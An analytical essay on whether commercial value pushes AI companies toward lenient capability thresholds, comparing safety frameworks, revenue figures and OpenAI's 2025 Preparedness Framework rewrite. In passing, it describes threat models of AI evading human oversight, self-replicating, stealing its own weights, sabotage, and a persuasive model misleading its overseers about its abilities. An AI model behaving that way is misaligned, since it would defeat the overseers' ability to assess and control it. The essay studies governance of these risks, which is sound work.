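# Commercial value of a capability as pressure toward lenient AI safety thresholds

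## How AI companies set capability thresholds, and where leniency can enter

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that came up with the idea.

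In most frameworks, the developer chooses risk categories to monitor separately. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. The last is included because a model that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Within a category, the developer defines a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a pause. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain such thresholds.

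Each company writes, applies and amends its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same two people also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and leaves approvals to internal bodies that it does not name. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a model's ability could lead to severe harm) behind its thresholds.

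Lawmakers have begun to require safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both texts let the company decide where to set its thresholds.

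### From a test score to a decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software. The developer's framework has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can break into well-defended computer systems without expert help. Staff test the model on ten practice networks, giving it good tools and many attempts because a determined attacker would do the same. They have decided in advance that a model that breaks into fewer than five networks is safely short of the threshold, and this one breaks into six.

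Practice networks are only a stand-in for real ones, so the score is not conclusive and leads to a closer review. Security specialists examine which networks withstood the model's attacks and whether the same defences would stop a real attack. A senior committee then decides that the model has reached the threshold. This decision triggers safeguards, such as filters on requests for attack code, identity checks for professionals who need the full ability, and tighter protection of the model's weights, since anyone who stole these files could run the model without the filters. Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the company releases the model if the committee judges the remaining risk acceptable.

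This sequence is closest to the one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls the preset score an "alert threshold". Once a model reaches one of the framework's main thresholds, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. OpenAI went through a similar sequence in public in 2026. In August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack, the higher of its two levels. On September 1, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

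### What the worry is

A developer that treats all its risk categories alike would set each threshold so that a model just below it, released with ordinary safeguards, carries about the same expected harm in every domain. Developers may instead accept more expected harm from capabilities that earn more money. Coding, autonomous agents and cyber skills sell far better than help with pathogens, so a company that did this would be strict about biology and relaxed about hacking even where the two are equally dangerous.

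Leniency means a looser threshold for equal risk, so a looser rule for cyberattack than for biological weapons is not evidence of it if cyberattacks do less damage or defenders recover from them faster. Nobody measures the expected harm at a threshold, so an outsider has to infer it from the threshold's wording and from what the company decides in particular cases.

A developer may reasonably accept more risk from a more useful capability, and Anthropic has committed to explaining in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. But revenue and usefulness tend to go together, so a loose threshold in a lucrative domain could result from either an honest weighing of benefits or a self-interested one. The company collects the revenue, while most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. Anthropic concedes the tension in general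 terms, writing that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Critics also complain that safety commitments are weakening across the board. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's current policy separates what it will do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. This is a serious change, and competition is part of the stated reason for it, but it applies to biological weapons as much as to AI research. Pressure from a capability's commercial value should instead make standards more lenient in some categories than in others, or loosen them in one category around the time its capability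 starts to sell.

### Five places where leniency can enter

Companies choose which risk categories to track before they set any thresholds. If a company does not track a domain, no test result in that domain can trigger anything under its framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A grave danger that nobody knows how to measure can therefore be excluded. OpenAI removed some categories from its tracked list in the 2025 rewrite that introduced these criteria. The table shows what five developers track, with the rows for Meta and xAI based on METR's December 2025 listing.

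| Developer and framework | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research | Misaligned AI or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
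| xAI (as of December 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

OpenAI's row may become outdated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet its legal duties, which additionally covers manipulation and loss of control. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

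The gap in Anthropic's row is the most striking because cyberattack is a commercially important domain and every other company in the table tracks it. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risk, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles other misuse under separate rules. It also reserves the right to hold back a model in cases the policy does not cover. Still, no level of hacking skill alone crosses a threshold in that policy, and any restraint over cyber risk is at the company's discretion.

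After choosing a capability category, a company decides how high to set the threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The AI research threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Partial help to a beginner is therefore enough to cross the first threshold, while the second requires fully replacing experts or doubling the pace of progress.

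The higher threshold for the more valuable ability may not be lenient, though it looks that way, because the two thresholds have no common unit. A little help to a would-be poisoner could add more expected deaths than a model that does half the engineering at an AI company. Someone who thinks the research threshold is too high has to argue that serious danger begins well before full replacement, and a comparison with the biology threshold doesn't establish that.

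The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, "especially for cyber". It pointed out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. If the cyber threshold is too high, those safeguards also come late.

Leniency can also enter more subtly, through a threshold's wording. Each condition joined by "and" shrinks the set of models that qualify. To reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, a model must find previously unknown flaws, develop ways to exploit them, do so across many well-protected systems, and manage without a person guiding each step. A model that did all this only against poorly protected systems could cause a good deal of damage and still fall below the threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, can catch some of these models, which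 is one reason to read a framework's levels together.

A threshold's tense and burden of proof also affect how lenient it is. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially as a result. Read literally, this wording lets the company declare the threshold crossed only after the acceleration has happened. In the same framework, a lower threshold for models able to evade oversight applies when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Doubt therefore counts toward crossing the oversight threshold but against crossing the AI research one.

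A fixed baseline makes a threshold stricter. Developers describe many dangers in terms of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model over what they could do without it, so the result depends on what "without it" means. Each new release adds only a little compared with last year's models, and a series of small steps might never cross the threshold. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

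Developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and outsiders have few guaranteed ways to review that judgment. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these judgments, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

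Leniency can enter through the testing method as easily as through the choice of who judges the results. A tester who prompts a model carelessly will underestimate its abilities. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Even well-run tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

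When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold itself. This can be sound practice, since an early test may turn out to be too easy. But a company that wanted to stop the alerts would do the same, and outsiders would have difficulty telling the two motives apart unless the company published the test results and its reasons.

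A company can still be lenient after conceding that a model has crossed a threshold, through the safeguards it then requires. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development too for one that reaches Critical. Anthropic's commitments vary by category. For its lower biological and chemical threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its existing package of misuse filters, access controls and security measures. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it mostly plans to report on the state of its models, its monitoring and the level of risk. Disclosure is cheaper than filters that turn customers away, but filters for biology are a known technique and nobody has an equally proven remedy for misalignment.

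When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a comparable model with weaker safeguards is already public. This is similar to the clauses that let developers relax their requirements when competitors do. For misuse categories, Google DeepMind also requires safeguards on use only when a model is released externally, so crossing a threshold need not slow the model's use inside the company.

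Its framework is unusual in giving a reason for the security level it recommends at each threshold, on a scale from the research institute RAND. For cyberattack it recommends slightly above the second of five levels, on the grounds that automated defence and social adaptation make higher security, "and the resulting costs to innovation", probably unwarranted. For biological and related weapons it recommends the same level, but its explanation does not mention innovation. The reason given is that the groups that would gain most from stealing the model are unlikely to be skilled at theft.

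Harm to innovation appears as a reason in the commercial domain but not in the biological one, as we would expect if commercial value encouraged leniency. The security levels fit this pattern less well. Google DeepMind recommends its strictest security, level four, for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, while acknowledging that the harm to innovation may be substantial. Few capabilities would be worth more to the company. But it qualifies the recommendation by saying that the whole field must adopt that level, and its framework allows weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models.

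## What a crossed threshold costs in each domain

People who suspect AI companies of being lenient about lucrative capabilities assume that restraint costs these companies much more in coding, autonomous agents and cyber than in biology. Revenue figures from 2026 support this for coding. There is less evidence for cyber and biology, and most of it is indirect.

### What the capabilities earn

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. In a later filing, it reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects roughly a month of recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds the past year's recorded revenue when a company is growing. Anthropic recorded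 $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter. The run rate at the end of 2025 was just over $9 billion, according to 吕 (2026) in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The total covers everything Anthropic sells. According to 吕, 75% to 85% of the money comes from businesses that connect their own software to the models and pay by use, and the main source of growth is Claude Code, the company's coding agent. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that serves investors, put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. The dollar figure appears to date from February, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. It probably also leaves out programmers who use Claude inside other companies' tools, so it is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*,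 the analysts Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) call Anthropic the clear winner in turning AI models into profit and credit Claude Code.

These figures all come from outsiders, but Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that business users of Claude who do not write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Heavy spending therefore seems to come from programmers and automated systems. The value of agents for general office work still depends more on future demand, though Anthropic told investors that Claude Cowork, its agent for such work, gained users faster after its January 2026 release than Claude Code had at the same stage.

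OpenAI's revenue figures come mainly from the press. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualised revenue at $50 billion in October. The company long depended on consumer subscriptions, which 吕 put at more than 65% of revenue in August. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that sales to businesses make up most of its revenue and doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026).

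At an internal meeting, OpenAI's leaders also attributed a surge in July to Codex, a workplace agent called ChatGPT Work and a new family of models. 赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, drew on a partial transcript obtained by CNBC. In it, the chairman, Bret Taylor, admits that OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in coding and hopes to win over Claude Code users who are unhappy with their bills. The executives had reason to sound optimistic because they were rallying staff before a possible share sale. The article also cites an outside estimate of nearly $60 billion in annualised revenue by the end of July, which looks too high compared with the October figure.

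None of these numbers separates out security products or life-science customers. They are good evidence that coding earns a great deal, but the view that hacking skill is worth far more than biological skill is an inference from who the customers are.

### Filters cost different amounts, delays do not

A company that restricts a capability loses only part of the revenue from it. The company loses the sales it turns away and the customers who leave in annoyance, and it pays for extra monitoring and staff. These losses depend on how well a safeguard can separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

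In cyber, dangerous uses are hard to separate from ordinary commercial ones. A programmer who asks a model to find security holes in her own code wants the same ability an intruder wants, so a filter strict enough to stop the intruder will also turn away some programmers. Cyber restrictions therefore cost a company some coding revenue, even if its dedicated security products earn little. A biology filter hardly affects people who use the model to write software, but it sometimes blocks harmless questions from biologists, and drug companies are paying customers too. Restrictions on biology cost little as long as those customers make up a small part of the business. That is plausible while coding drives the growth, but a company that came to depend on drug discovery would lose much more revenue to its biology filters.

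All this changes if the developer responds to a crossed threshold by delaying the release. A general-purpose model is a single product, so if concerns about its biological abilities delay it for a month, programmers wait too. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July, according to press reports, to $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company, or a little over $5 billion a month. As a rough estimate, delaying all of that growth by a month would reduce the company's revenue over the following year by about $5 billion. This overstates the loss, because not all growth comes from new models, but the loss would be the same whichever risk category caused the delay.

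Commercial pressure against delaying a release should thus affect every risk category about equally. The uneven pressure that critics describe should affect safeguards that inconvenience one domain's paying users, and any threshold that triggers those safeguards.

### Why AI research ability is valuable even unsold

A developer can profit from a model's ability to do AI research without ever selling that ability. It can have the model write training code, run experiments and check the results for errors. If this speeds up work on the next model, the company reaches the market sooner with a better product, and can then use that model to build the one after it.

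Anthropic already works partly in this way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company telling investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a June 2026 Anthropic Institute publication reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Code output is a crude measure of progress, since shipping eight times as much code does not necessarily mean making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI also tracks how much research its own agents can complete.

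In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, Anthropic is itself the most valuable customer for Claude's research ability.

A strict AI research threshold would therefore burden the company in ways that don't appear in its sales figures. The safeguards would restrict the company's own work by limiting what its agents may run, requiring human review of their experiments, and perhaps slowing its pace. An outsider who judged the commercial stakes by revenue would rank AI research near the bottom, though it may belong at the top.

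### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model has reached a worrying level of ability in three domains, and the company must decide in each whether to add safeguards. The numbers in the table are invented and in millions of dollars. In each domain, safeguards reduce expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability) by $500 million. The company would bear 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers for example, and other people would bear the rest. Society's total loss from adding safeguards includes the company's loss and whatever customers lose by having a less useful product.

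| Domain | Expected harm avoided | Part the company bears | Company's loss from acting | Does the company act? | Society's total loss from acting | Would society want action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 500 | 50 | 20 | Yes | 40 | Yes |
| Cyber | 500 | 50 | 200 | No | 300 | Yes |
| Coding | 500 | 50 | 2,000 | No | 3,000 | No |

The company compares the 50 of harm it would bear with what it would lose by adding safeguards, so it adds them only in biology. Society compares the full 500 of harm with the total value lost, and would want safeguards in both biology and cyber. In coding, safeguards would destroy 3,000 of value to avoid 500 of harm, so even someone with no financial stake in the company would leave them out.

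A looser threshold for a lucrative capability does not by itself prove bias. The company has strict rules for biology and loose ones for cyber and coding, but commercial interest biased its judgement on cyber and not on coding. Someone who saw only its decisions might wrongly attribute the loose coding rule to commercial interest too.

The result depends heavily on the 500. With the other numbers unchanged, society would want coding safeguards once they avoided more than 3,000 of harm, while the company would wait until they avoided more than 20,000, since it bears only a tenth of the harm. If the harm avoided fell between those figures, the coding rule would be too loose as well. The same calculation gives 300 and 2,000 for cyber, and 40 and 200 for biology. This imaginary company therefore requires too much avoided harm before adding safeguards in all three domains, by a factor of five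 in biology and almost seven in the other two. Its biology rule looks responsible only because the harm there exceeds both figures. To show that a real coding threshold was too loose, a critic would need an estimate of the harm.

The table also assumes that customers go without the product when the company restrains it. Many would switch to a competitor, so the company would lose its 2,000 while society lost much less, widening the gap between private and public interest. But if the competitor's model were just as dangerous and had no safeguards, much of the harm would still occur, and the company's restraint would prevent far less than 500 in harm. Companies use this possibility to defend clauses that relax their requirements when rivals do not match them.

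### Why the company bears so little of the harm

The 10% is invented too, but there are good reasons to think the real share is small. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace to their source, and that many harms from AI would fall on third parties. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares such harms to pollution but adds that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the case rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

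For the worst harms, the company's share of the loss may be far below a tenth, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A disaster that cost a hundred times Anthropic's value would cost its shareholders no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Insurance would not cover the rest. Nolan reports a warning in the S-1 that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

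Fines add little to the cost of crossing a threshold. The maximum penalty under California's Senate Bill 53 is $1 million per violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Can a safety-minded company afford restraint?

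In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that even Anthropic, whose founders set it up with safety in mind, would soon be unable to choose to lose money for the public good. A developer that wants to influence AI has to stay among the leaders, which takes enormous computing power. Only large technology companies and a few big investors can pay for that, and they will not put billions into a model that the developer might shelve for reasons beyond its legal liability when they could fund a less scrupulous competitor instead. Hermle and Leicht concluded that even a developer founded for safety must therefore behave like any other profit-maximising company, and that the safety policies it writes for itself "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

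Their main example was OpenAI. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days, after Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and his staff.

Some later evidence supports the critics. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, later said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Under that policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on, which could have been ruinous. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He was explaining why the company had loosened its policy, so he had a reason to dwell on the old one's faults, but he still gives an insider's account of the mechanism that critics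 suspect.

Computing contracts add to the pressure, because a developer that slowed down would still have to pay its suppliers on schedule while its revenue came in late. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of the contracts require payment even for unused capacity.

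The investor part of the argument looks weaker now, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, so new shareholders could not vote out a cautious management. The company also has ample cash, $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count, though he reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

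Anthropic has given up a large customer on principle. In February 2026, Nolan recounts, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a leading developer must maximise profit. But the dispute was over particular uses, and it cost the company much less than withholding a flagship model would have.

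Money from investors can also pay for caution. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a study that found competition can lead developers to sacrifice safety for speed. The study also found that in a market with few firms, extra resources can make developers safer, because they can then spend on both safety and capability. Under the same model, firms may even welcome regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them slow down without falling behind.

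### What an accident would cost the company

Hermle and Leicht accepted that safe and reliable AI is often the best product to sell. Defenders of the companies take that point much further, arguing that even a company that cares only about long-term profit has reason to be careful, because a serious incident would bring lawsuits, scare off customers and invite regulation. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests more cautiously that the damage to trust and reputation from risky releases could outweigh short-term competitive pressure.

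*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this idea mathematically. One company provides an AI model and other firms build products on it. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider recovers part of its safety spending. Competition among the firms generally leads to more safety investment. The model assumes that the firms are all alike, which real customers are not, but its basic mechanism fits Anthropic's business well enough. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and customers that size can insist on safety and take their money elsewhere.

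In the invented example, this reply amounts to the claim that the company bears more than 10% of the harm. That claim matters most for cyber, where the decision flips once the company's share passes 40%, because the company then saves more than the 200 it loses. For coding, no share would be enough, since even the full harm of 500 is less than the 2,000 at stake.

Customer demand for safety is weakest in cyber. Customers will pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, because they would bear the loss. They have much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help attack somebody else. A hospital that loses its records to an intruder was probably never the developer's customer, and it may never learn which model the intruder used.

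## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its risk categories

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. On April 15, 2025, it replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it used to judge its Astra model in September 2026. The rewrite is useful for checking for commercial pressure because OpenAI changed the rules for several domains at once, and some of those domains bring in far more revenue than others. If revenue shaped the result, the rules on coding, agents and hacking should have loosened more than those on weapons.

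OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covered acting without supervision, spreading to other computers and doing AI research. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate Medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and High or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

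Version 2 has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is OpenAI's name for the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI moved the rest of model autonomy, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, to a new list of "Research Categories" that it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework, dropped the Low and Medium ratings, and narrowed the scope of its promise to test models specially trained for misuse.

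### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI said the two lower ratings had played no part in its decisions, which was true because nothing happened under the old rules until a model reached High. But the ratings did show how close a model had come. In its *Deep research System Card* (2025), published seven weeks before the rewrite, OpenAI rated deep research, an agent that carries out long research tasks on the web, Medium in all four categories. Readers could see that the product had the highest rating at which OpenAI could still release it. Under version 2 it would be rated only "below High", and readers would have to work out from the test results how far below.

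In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the old scale because it had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. His point is strongest for cybersecurity. A model used to be rated Medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed. To reach High in version 2, a model has to automate attacks or the discovery of security flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything, and that this would already be frightening. The old Medium level described almost exactly that situation, but it triggered no safeguards, so removing it took away a public warning without changing OpenAI's protections.

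OpenAI also changed what it must show before releasing a model rated High. It used to rerun the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on and check that the rating had fallen to Medium. It now calls that approach flawed, and Stein-Perlman agrees. A safeguard that blocks a plain request may fail against a user who tries to trick the model, so the second test is weak evidence of how the safeguards hold up against determined attackers. In version 2, OpenAI assesses directly whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This method is better, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much risk may remain, which leaves more room for judgement than a rating did.

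### How the thresholds moved

A higher threshold is more lenient because a model has to be more dangerous to cross it. The table compares the old and new wording.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | Unaided, develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Sideways |
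| Cyber, Critical | Unaided, exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and executes new kinds of attack | Unaided, exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and executes new kinds of attack | Down |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Helps people with basic training make a weapon, or lets an expert develop a new threat | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, compared with 2021 tools | Mixed |
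| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone at all make a known one, or automates the whole process | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or automates the whole process | Up |
| Autonomy, then self-improvement, High | Does "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" | Helps as much as giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Probably up |
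| Autonomy, then self-improvement, Critical | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research unaided | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Up |

Mowshowitz called the cyber thresholds "essentially unchanged", and for High that seems right. "Reasonably hardened" targets are easier to attack than "hardened" ones, but a model no longer qualifies by following somebody else's detailed plan. The change to Critical is more significant than he acknowledged. The old wording required a model to break into all software, which no model could be shown to do, so a company could have used it to avoid the rating for years. OpenAI changed "all" to "many", and in September 2026 it cited Astra's ability to exploit flaws across many well-protected systems when it declared the model Critical.

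Mowshowitz found the biology thresholds stronger, and the fixed 2021 baseline supports him. But OpenAI also deleted two triggers. A model no longer reaches High for helping an expert create a weak but novel threat, although in 2023 OpenAI had called this a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats. And a model that lets anyone, trained or not, produce a known weapon no longer reaches Critical. So OpenAI loosened part of the rule in biology, where restraint costs little revenue, and tightened part of it in cyber, where restraint costs more. Only the wording for AI research changed in the direction commercial pressure would lead one to expect.

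### From autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI split up its model autonomy category because it saw a distinct danger in AI self-improvement, which could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in a way that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. It judged that its accounts of how the other dangers could lead to disaster were not developed enough for full tracking. These dangers included long-range autonomy (a model's ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction) and autonomous replication (its ability to survive and spread on its own).

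Mowshowitz agreed that the dangers were distinct but rejected the rest. He argued that autonomy was developing fast and that results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested models were already close to replicating themselves. He wanted OpenAI to keep the old Critical definition, under which a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild was dangerous whatever else it could do. He accepted that the old trigger about a model stealing its own weights remained in the cyber category.

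Mowshowitz objected that the new Critical threshold would be recognized too late. One of its two definitions applies when a model produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, three new generations will have arrived before OpenAI can say that the first one crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but Mowshowitz also objected to that one as far too high.

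Critics disagree about the High threshold. Stein-Perlman thought it was low enough, because models below it are not frightening in this respect. Mowshowitz wondered why OpenAI used a 2024 baseline for its researchers' productivity but a 2021 baseline for biology. He reckoned that with a 2021 baseline for both, OpenAI would already have been very close to High in April 2025.

The consequences of crossing the threshold changed even more than its wording. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released a model that rated High for autonomy unless safeguards brought the rating back to Medium. For a coding agent able to do open-ended machine-learning work, a safeguard that lowered the score would have removed the ability engineers were paying for. The main alternative was to sell the agent only to trusted customers, which OpenAI had named as a possible safeguard. Under version 2, a High rating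 for self-improvement requires security controls to protect the model from theft but does not require limits on who may use it.

This was potentially the most commercially valuable change in the rewrite. It was not yet worth much in April 2025, because OpenAI then depended on consumer subscriptions and had rated its newest agent only Medium risk. But OpenAI's introduction to version 2 already described its systems as "increasingly agentic", and coding agents have since become the main source of growth at OpenAI's closest rival.

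OpenAI could defend the change on safety grounds, because the danger it describes is a lab improving its own models faster than people can supervise them, and keeping a coding agent from outside programmers would do little to prevent that. The stronger objection concerns use inside the company. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only in the cyber category. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that a High rating for self-improvement would trigger them too, and Mowshowitz asked how a company could have a model that might improve itself without applying those requirements. Such safeguards would burden OpenAI's own research, where this ability is worth most to the company.

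### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracks a category only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It took these criteria partly from a framework by Meta. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion it fails. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

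Excluding persuasion as unmeasurable is hard to justify, because OpenAI had been testing for it and publishing ratings. Whether its harms are severe enough is arguable, since a manipulated election could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people. Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical explanation was the last criterion, on the theory that a society can recover from propaganda. He objected that persuasion may be irreversible in practice because the people it has convinced will not want to undo it. He also noted that a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, could persuade its overseers that it lacked that ability.

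How convincing this is depends on whether persuasion at that level is possible, which nobody knew in 2025. Stein-Perlman, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, thought that removing the category "seems right". He worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but much less about models that change people's opinions, which had been OpenAI's focus. The old category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). OpenAI kept a little of both in the new research list, under long-range autonomy and a category for models that undermine their own safeguards.

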